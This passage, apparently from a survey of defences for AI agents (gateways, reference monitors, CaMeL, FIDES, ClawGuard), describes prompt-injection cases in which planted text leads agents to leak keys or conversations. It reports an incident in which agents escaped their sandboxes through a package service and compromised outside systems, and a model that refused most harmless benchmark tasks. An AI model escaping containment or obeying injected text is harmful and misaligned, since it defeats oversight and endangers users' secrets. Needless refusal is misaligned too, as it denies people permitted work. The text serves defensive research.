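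### One gateway or many checks?

A GAF puts its checks at one point, as a WAF does. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) argues for a similar gateway between agents and their tool servers. Administrators can then apply one policy to every agent in the company instead of relying on each user to configure their own. *Bounded Agents* (2026) adds that nothing a model writes can override the gateway's refusal, because a refused action never reaches its target system. *GatewayBench* (2026) compared seven gateways and found that those which organise tools in a hierarchy resisted injections through tools markedly better than those which present one flat list.

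These benefits depend on the agent's actions going through the gateway. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes its own gateway, acknowledges that a compromised agent can bypass the gateway by using built-in tools, and that a series of permitted calls can together cause harm. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that a gateway also can't control memory reads or code running in a sandbox. A central gateway can also slow every agent down, or stop them all if it fails.

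In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari U (2026) worked out how much each position can cover. They listed 15 paths by which an agent can act, such as calling a remote tool, starting a program or leaving a task running in the background.

| Where the check sits | Paths it always checks (of 15) | What it can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tool servers | 1 | The full tool request |
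| Gateway for remote and local tool servers, with direct network access blocked | 3 | The full tool request |
| The agent's own permission system | 5 | Tool name, parameters and session |
| Operating system kernel | 13 | Files, addresses and processes, but not the tool or session |

The kernel covers the most paths, a theoretical maximum of 13, but reveals the least about what an action means. The researchers replayed 15 actions, covering four of the paths, against real products. ActPlane, a kernel-level control, checked seven of them, none of which were tool calls. A gateway combined with the agent's own permissions checked only the seven tool calls, so running both would have covered 14 of the 15 actions. The experiment measured which actions each control checked, so it doesn't show how many attacks the combination would stop.

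Spreading checks through the runtime creates a different risk, that they might apply the same policy inconsistently. Shaw (2026), in *One Policy, Four Interception Points*, tested this on Oathpost, a system Shaw built. Its four checks sit in the agent's code, at an MCP gateway, in a network proxy and in a coding agent's hook, and all get their decisions from one central service. In 1,865 comparisons, the other three checks reached the same decision as the one in the agent's code and left the same records. In five further cases with extremely large numbers, however, the hook failed to process the request and never contacted the service. Depending on the settings, the action was either refused without a record or allowed to continue.

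The checks also differed in which cases they could inspect. Of 1,540 test cases, 1,195 couldn't go through the MCP gateway and 1,188 couldn't go through the hook. Most of these gaps came from how the tests were set up, but 317 at the gateway and 331 at the hook did not. On one laptop, the median decision took 40 milliseconds in the agent's code and 92 at the gateway.

Toyoda and colleagues count file operations by an agent's built-in tools among the paths that only the kernel can check, but Shaw's hook receives the file path when a coding agent uses its own file tool. Permission checks inside some agents may therefore cover more than the five paths in that count.

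These studies support using one central policy with checks in several places. A company then keeps the gateway's main advantage, a consistent set of rules, without assuming that every action passes through the gateway. The central service can still fail, and each additional check can contain a bug like the one in the hook. A company that can afford only a gateway can block other network routes and, as *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) advises, treat anything the gateway doesn't cover as unknown rather than safe.

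Gateways could also become better detectors. Li and colleagues suggest adding a field to MCP that sends the user's original prompt and the agent's reasoning with each tool call, so that the gateway could compare the action with the request. The runtime, not the model, would have to supply the prompt, because a hijacked model could invent a plausible one.

### The models side by side

| Model | Evidence | Unit of judgement | Response | Typical blind spot |
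|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web application firewall | Contents of web requests | One request | Allow or block | Attacks that match no known pattern |
| Network intrusion detection | Network traffic | A packet or connection | Alert, sometimes block | Encrypted content and local activity |
| Host intrusion detection | Audit records or system calls | A user's or program's departure from its profile | Alert, sometimes block | Misuse of a valid account |
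| Endpoint detection and response | Files, programs and connections on many machines | A chain of events | Alert, block or remove a threat | The request behind an action |
| Generative Application Firewall | Prompts, outputs and tool calls that pass through it | A prompt, or a whole conversation | Block, redact, redirect or alert | Actions that take another route |
| Checks in the agent's runtime, such as PRISM | Context and proposed tool calls | One action, given the session so far | Warn, redact or block | What a program does once it has started |
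| Session analysis, such as ADR | Prompts, reasoning and tool calls in local logs | A whole session | Alert | Damage done before the analysis runs |

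## How do they compare with models that enforce a policy without detecting attacks?

Most of the models in the table above act only when something looks suspicious. An older approach in computer security is to decide in advance what a program may do, and to enforce that decision whether or not anyone notices an attack. In the Jira case, a company could forbid sending the contents of private keys over the network, whatever the ticket contains.

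### Older ideas applied to the ticket

James Anderson described the reference monitor in a 1972 study for the US Air Force. A reference monitor checks every request a program makes for a resource, such as a file or network connection, against a policy. Anderson required that programs be unable to tamper with the monitor or bypass it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test completely. The trusted computing base is everything that must work correctly for the policy to hold, including the monitor and the policy itself. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper from Google, NVIDIA and several universities, puts the operating system, sandbox, policy and monitor inside an agent's trusted computing base and leaves out the model and most tools.

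PRISM partly enforces a policy without detecting attacks, through a fixed rule that protects the key folder. But it falls short of Anderson's first two requirements because it shares a process with other code and monitors only its own traffic.

Saltzer and Schroeder set out two related principles in 1975. Least privilege means giving a program only the permissions its task requires. An agent that summarises a ticket needs to read only that ticket, so it should have no access to the key folder. Complete mediation means checking every request, whichever route it takes. If the monitor checks the agent's file tool but not its shell commands, the agent can still read the key through the shell.

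Information flow control governs what happens to data after a program has read it. The system labels each piece of data and keeps the label attached when a program copies the data or combines it with other data. This suits tasks in which the agent needs a secret. For example, an agent that deploys software could use a key to log in to the company's server, and the system would check the key's label and block the agent from sending the key to an unknown address.

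Zero trust, which NIST described in 2020 guidance, drops the assumption that a request is safe because it comes from inside the company's network. Each service checks the requester's identity and permissions. This gives limited protection in the Jira case, because the hijacked agent has a valid identity and would pass the identity check. Zero trust helps if the company gives the agent a short-lived credential that grants access only to the ticket. It also helps after the key is stolen if the servers that accept the key also require proof that the login comes from a company device.

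### Why treat the model as untrusted?

Operating system designers assume that any application might request anything, so they build in checks that refuse disallowed requests. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model in an agent the same way. The monitor then refuses to release the key whatever the cause of the request, whether a ticket misled the model, the model made a mistake, or its training left it with goals its owner doesn't share.

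One reason for this position is that attackers have repeatedly got past models trained to resist attacks, first in image recognition and later in language models. Another reason applies to using a second model as the guard. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, consider a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests. A 1% failure rate might be tolerable if failures were random, but an attacker can search for inputs that cause them. Nobody can prove that the model will always enforce the policy, either.

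Fixed rules are also easier to improve safely. If an operator shortens the list of permitted actions, a working monitor still blocks everything it blocked before. Changing a classifier can introduce new misses, as happened when Anthropic improved auto mode.

One argument against adding other defenses is that models now resist most injections by themselves. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* accepts that better models reduce successful attacks and objects only to relying on them alone. The remaining risk depends on scale and stakes. If 10,000 agents read the same planted page and one in a thousand obeyed it, ten would be hijacked. A company might accept that if the result were misleading summaries, but not if it were stolen keys.

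### Eleven attacks on agent products

The same paper classifies eleven attacks on products such as Microsoft Copilot, ChatGPT and the coding agent Devin by the security principle each one violated. Its summary table and descriptions of the attacks don't fully match.

| Principle | Attacks marked in the summary table (of 11) | Attacks whose description names it |
|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow | 11 | 11 |
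| Least privilege | 6 | 7 |
| Complete mediation | 3 | 4 |
| Protecting the trusted computing base from tampering | 2 | 3 |
| Allowing for human error | 2 | 1 |

In the ChatGPT case, a malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory that made it keep sending the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The app treated its memory as a trusted record of the user's preferences but let outside content write to it, so the attacker had in effect tampered with a trusted component. The app also violated least privilege because it could contact any server, whether or not the user's request required it. Nothing stopped private conversations from flowing to an untrusted destination. A rule preventing any one of these flaws could have limited the damage, even if no detector had detected the planted text.

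In the Claude Code case, an instruction hidden in a code file led the agent to read secrets such as API keys and send them out. Anthropic had required human approval for many commands that could contact unknown servers, but had exempted a network command that seemed harmless but could also carry data. A rule about where secrets may go would have covered that command, whereas a list of dangerous commands covers only the commands someone thought of.

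Secure information flow appears in all eleven cases partly because the paper defines it broadly. Violations include leaking secrets but also, in one Devin case, accepting instructions from an unknown origin, so almost any indirect prompt injection would count. The sample is also narrow, since ten of the eleven attacks come from the blog of security researcher Johann Rehberger, a co-author of the paper. The analysis shows where a rule could have intervened, but nobody built the rules and tested them against the attacks.

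### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, stops untrusted text from choosing the agent's actions. In *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security*, Schneier (2025) wrote that it seemed like an important advance. CaMeL builds on Simon Willison's proposal to divide the work between two models. A privileged model receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the tools' outputs, and writes a short program that sets out the steps. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text and answers questions about it, but can't call tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks any security policies before each tool call.

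For the Jira task, the program would fetch the ticket, have the quarantined model summarize it, and show the user the summary. The hidden instruction could corrupt the summary, but it couldn't add a step that reads a key.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL in systems where one agent hands parts of a task to others. They ran 949 attack cases against each of five models and set no security policies, so the results reflect only CaMeL's separation of the plan from the data.

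| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

All the attacks that still succeeded, about nine of 4,745, exploited messages between agents, which the original design for a single agent doesn't cover.

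On a separate set of 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the losses occurred because CaMeL commits to a plan before seeing the data. If a ticket shows that a second document is needed, an ordinary agent can open it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allowed for that possibility. In some tasks, a helper agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, and the program continued without accounting for the change. The researchers also had to add the exact format of each tool's results to the tool's description, because the privileged model writes code for data it never sees.

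GPT-5.5 is the clearest example of the trade-off. It resisted every attack without CaMeL, so in this test adding CaMeL only reduced the number of tasks it completed. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the benchmark may lack stronger attacks, and cite a public competition in which attackers succeeded against every leading model. For a strong model, then, the reason to use CaMeL is to guard against attacks that the benchmark doesn't contain. Relying on the model's own caution can also reduce the number of tasks completed. Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks in the attack benchmark, possibly because it associated the setting with attacks.

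CaMeL also leaves the attacker some influence. Untrusted data can determine which of a program's existing branches runs and supply values that the program uses. If the user asks the agent to email a report to the address given in a ticket, whoever edits the ticket chooses the recipient without changing the plan. Preventing this requires a policy about data, which the test did not include.

### Following data with labels

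Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, a system from Microsoft that enforces such policies. One label records who may read a piece of data, and another records who could have written it. When the runtime combines two pieces of data, x and y, the labels combine as follows:

- readers of the result = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)
- possible writers of the result = writers(x) ∪ writers(y)

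Only people allowed to read both pieces may read the result, and anyone who could have written either piece may have influenced it. Applied to the Jira task, the labels might look like this:

| Data | Who may read it | Who may have written it |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | Everyone | The user |
| The ticket | Company staff | Anyone who can file a ticket |
| The private key | The user | The user |
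| All three combined | The user | The user and anyone who can file a ticket |

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows an action with consequences only if everything that influenced it came from trusted sources. The second allows data to leave through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel may also read the data. The web request in the Jira attack breaks both, since a stranger's text led to it and the attacker's server isn't allowed to read the key. The second policy alone would keep the key from leaving, but it wouldn't stop a hijacked agent from deleting files.

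Applied simply, these policies would leave an agent unable to do much. Once the ticket enters the context, every later decision counts as influenced by it, and the agent can't even message the summary to a colleague. FIDES therefore stores the ticket in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool without reading its contents. To get information about the ticket, it can query an isolated model that answers in a fixed format. A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, so a policy might allow it to influence an action that free text may not influence.

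With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo, which originally had 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals. Under policy enforcement, it also completed more tasks than a simpler agent, by 8% on average with GPT-4o and 16% with OpenAI's o1. With the policies switched off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the simple agent, and attacks succeeded against both. The policies provide the protection, and the variables mainly help the agent stay useful under them. FIDES doesn't control what an observer can infer from the agent's choice of actions. For example, if the agent contacts a website only when a secret document mentions a merger, an observer can learn of the merger from the visit even if the agent sends none of the document's text.

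### ClawGuard takes its rules from the request

CaMeL fixes the agent's plan in advance, while *ClawGuard* fixes the agent's permissions and lets it plan as it goes. Before the agent calls any tool, the model reads the user's request and lists the websites, files and commands the task should need. No outside text has entered the context yet, so an attacker who works only through tool results can't influence the list. The user reviews the list and can change it. ClawGuard then adds fixed rules from the operator, such as a ban on opening folders that hold credentials. The task's own rules can't override the operator's.

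ClawGuard blocks a proposed call if it matches a forbidden pattern, allows it if everything in it is on the permitted list, and otherwise asks the user to decide. In the Jira attack, the fixed rule would block the attempt to read the key. It would also block that read if an employee wanted the agent to install the key on a new server.

Three of the tests hid the attacks in skills or tool servers, where models resist them least. The percentages are averages over five models.

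| Test | Attacks | Prevented without ClawGuard | Prevented with ClawGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkillInject | 84 | 56.7% | 86.7% |
| MCPTox | 438 | 62.1% | 89.5% |
| MCP Security Bench | 280 | 75.9% | 94.2% |

On three older benchmarks with attacks in web pages and files, the models prevented at least 92.8% of attacks even without ClawGuard. The paper claims that ClawGuard raised this to 100% in every case, but its results show 99.1% and 99.8% for two of the models on one benchmark.

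How much performance the agents lost depended on whether the user granted approvals. Across 1,278 ordinary tasks, the agents kept 87.4% of their normal performance when the researchers refused every request for approval, and 95.1% when they allowed up to three approvals per task. Performance fell most on web tasks, to 78.5% of normal without approvals, because these tasks involve more sites that the user's original request doesn't mention.

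Every approval request was refused in the attack tests, so the protection they measured goes with the 87.4%, not the 95.1%. An operator who wants the 95.1% has to let users approve actions, and the tests didn't measure how many attacks those users would let through. If users reviewed requests no more carefully than Anthropic's paid testers did, they would approve most of the attacks that reached them.

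ClawGuard enforces its rules mechanically, but the rules come from a model's estimate of what the user wants, so protection also depends on that model. In a test with suspicious skills from a public collection (the paper gives a total of 283, but its categories add up to 238), protection against attempts to gain extra permissions rose from 11% to 66% with the weakest model and reached 94% at best. Weaker models wrote less precise rules and sometimes treated malicious behaviour as part of the task.

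### Writing a policy for an open-ended task

Christodorescu and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an agent that works on GitLab, a site where programmers track and discuss their code. A user tells the agent to comment on an issue that the work is finished. A strict policy lets the agent only open that issue and write in the comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, so the policy has to change. Starting again with an empty context is safe but discards what the agent has learned. Updating the policy in place means deciding on new permissions while the context contains a stranger's text.

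The agent may then discover that the issue depends on another issue. Reading both would give the user a better summary, but the idea came from text on a web page, just as an injected instruction would. Permissions are easier to set for phone apps, because an app's developer knows what the app is for and picks from a fixed list, whereas nobody knows an agent's purpose until the user types a request.

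Policies are also hard to word precisely enough to enforce. A company may tell its agents not to share sensitive data, but a reference monitor can enforce that rule only if the policy specifies which files are sensitive and who counts as an outsider. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes translating such instructions into a formal policy and checking that both versions lead to the same decision in every situation. It acknowledges that no procedure can check this with certainty, because ordinary language is ambiguous. Even a perfect monitor would therefore guarantee only that the agent obeys the formal policy, which may not match what the company meant.

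One response is to give up some of the agent's flexibility. Willison welcomed a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues whose design patterns deliberately stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks. These limits make sense for an agent that only sorts invoices, since its designer can list everything it needs, but they defeat the purpose of a general assistant like OpenClaw.

Information flow control has a similar problem, because a model mixes everything it reads and no reliable method can determine which inputs shaped a given sentence. To be safe, the system has to assume that all of them did. If an agent has read files from ten departments, only people with access to all ten may see the text it then writes, and as it reads more, soon nobody may see its output. Researchers are trying to estimate how much each input influenced an output, for example by removing the input and observing what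 changes. Such estimates could allow less restrictive labels, but they would also make the protection depend on probabilities again.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) reduces the problem by checking each part of a tool call separately. If an error log contains the name of a file that failed, trusted code can check that name and allow it only in the file field. The log's contents can't be used to choose the tool, mark a change as approved or trigger a second attempt. In 400 coding episodes, the agent safely completed 231 tasks, and no unauthorised action got through. The other 169 include any episodes in which the system couldn't interpret the model's output, so the checks may not have caused all of these failures.

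Rules can also have gaps. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of their sandboxes during internal evaluations, with some of the models' safeguards turned off. The sandboxes blocked direct internet connections, but the agents could reach a shared service for downloading software packages that could make requests for them. They compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. No outside attacker directed the agents. The paper treats this as a failure to achieve complete mediation, not a flaw in the principle. That reading is fair, but the incident also shows how hard it is to find every route before a capable agent does. None of the positions that Toyoda and colleagues compared could always check all 15 paths on their list.

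### Permitted actions that do harm

Even a complete policy permits some harmful actions. A customer support agent must be able to approve refunds, so an attacker who persuades it to approve a fraudulent one breaks no rule about tools. A limit on the amount reduces the loss without preventing it. The attacks that *ClawGuard* reports as still succeeding with GPT-5.4 (six according to its text, five according to its results) were of this kind. They were disguised as company guidelines and led the agent to skew a score or slant a document without using any forbidden file or website.

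Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, call the missing property judgement integrity. Let q be the user's request, d the material the agent has to assess, and J(q, d) its decision. An attacker adds text δ that has no bearing on the correct answer, such as self-praise in a research paper the agent is reviewing. Judgement integrity then requires:

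J(q, d ⊕ δ) = J(q, d)

where d ⊕ δ is the material with the extra text. The agent should give the paper the same mark with or without the self-praise. No reference monitor can enforce this by looking at tool calls, because "accept" and "reject" are both permitted answers.

Qu and colleagues rated defences on this property and three others: whether the agent follows only the user's instructions, whether data goes only where it is allowed to go, and whether tools do only what they are declared to do.

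| Defence | Instructions | Data flow | Judgement | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectors that look for injected text (PromptArmor, PIA-Detection) | Partial | Partial | Partial | None |
| Task Shield, a model that compares actions with the user's goal | Partial | Partial | None | None |
| CaMeL | Full | Full | None | None |

The ratings come from analysing the designs, not from attacking them. CaMeL's rating of "full" for data flow assumes that somebody has written suitable policies and that the software tracks every dependency. Peters-Gill and colleagues note that CaMeL's software can miss dependencies, because a value may keep its trusted label even when an untrusted condition determined it.

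None of these defences covers malicious tools. If a currency converter contains code that reads the user's keys, CaMeL would treat a call to it as an ordinary step in the plan. A sandbox that enforces least privilege on the tool could stop it from reading the keys. Operating-system records could reveal this behaviour, as they did for many of the altered tools in ACE.

### Using both

Enforcement is the stronger protection where a company can say exactly what must never happen. It works against attacks with new wording, and it doesn't produce many false alarms when attacks are rare, although a badly written rule can block legitimate work every day. Detection covers cases that nobody could write a rule for, such as a slanted review or a permitted refund that doesn't fit the customer's history. It also alerts the company to attacks. A monitor that blocks the release of a key records the event,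 but the security team still has to trace it to the ticket. At Uber, detection also showed how often employees shared credentials, which helped the company decide what to block.

Published systems combine detection and policy enforcement in different ways, which determines how much harm a detector's mistake can do. In Zhao and colleagues' design, the strictest rule takes precedence, so an action that another rule forbids stays blocked even if a scanner wrongly returns "benign". Claude Code's auto mode gives its classifier more power, because the classifier's approval replaces the user's. An attack that the classifier misses goes ahead unless a permission rule or the optional operating-system sandbox stops it, so an operator who uses auto mode has good reason to turn the sandbox on.

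*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes putting the whole sequence into a layer beneath the agent that the agent can't bypass. The layer would screen and label outside text before the model reads it, keep the labels on anything the agent saves to memory, and use the operating system's kernel to check what the agent's tools actually do. Keeping labels on saved memory could help against Chu's refund attack. Even if the screening missed the text hidden in the customer's PDF, the saved rule would still be labelled as coming from an outside document when the agent retrieved it, and a policy could stop it from authorising a payment.
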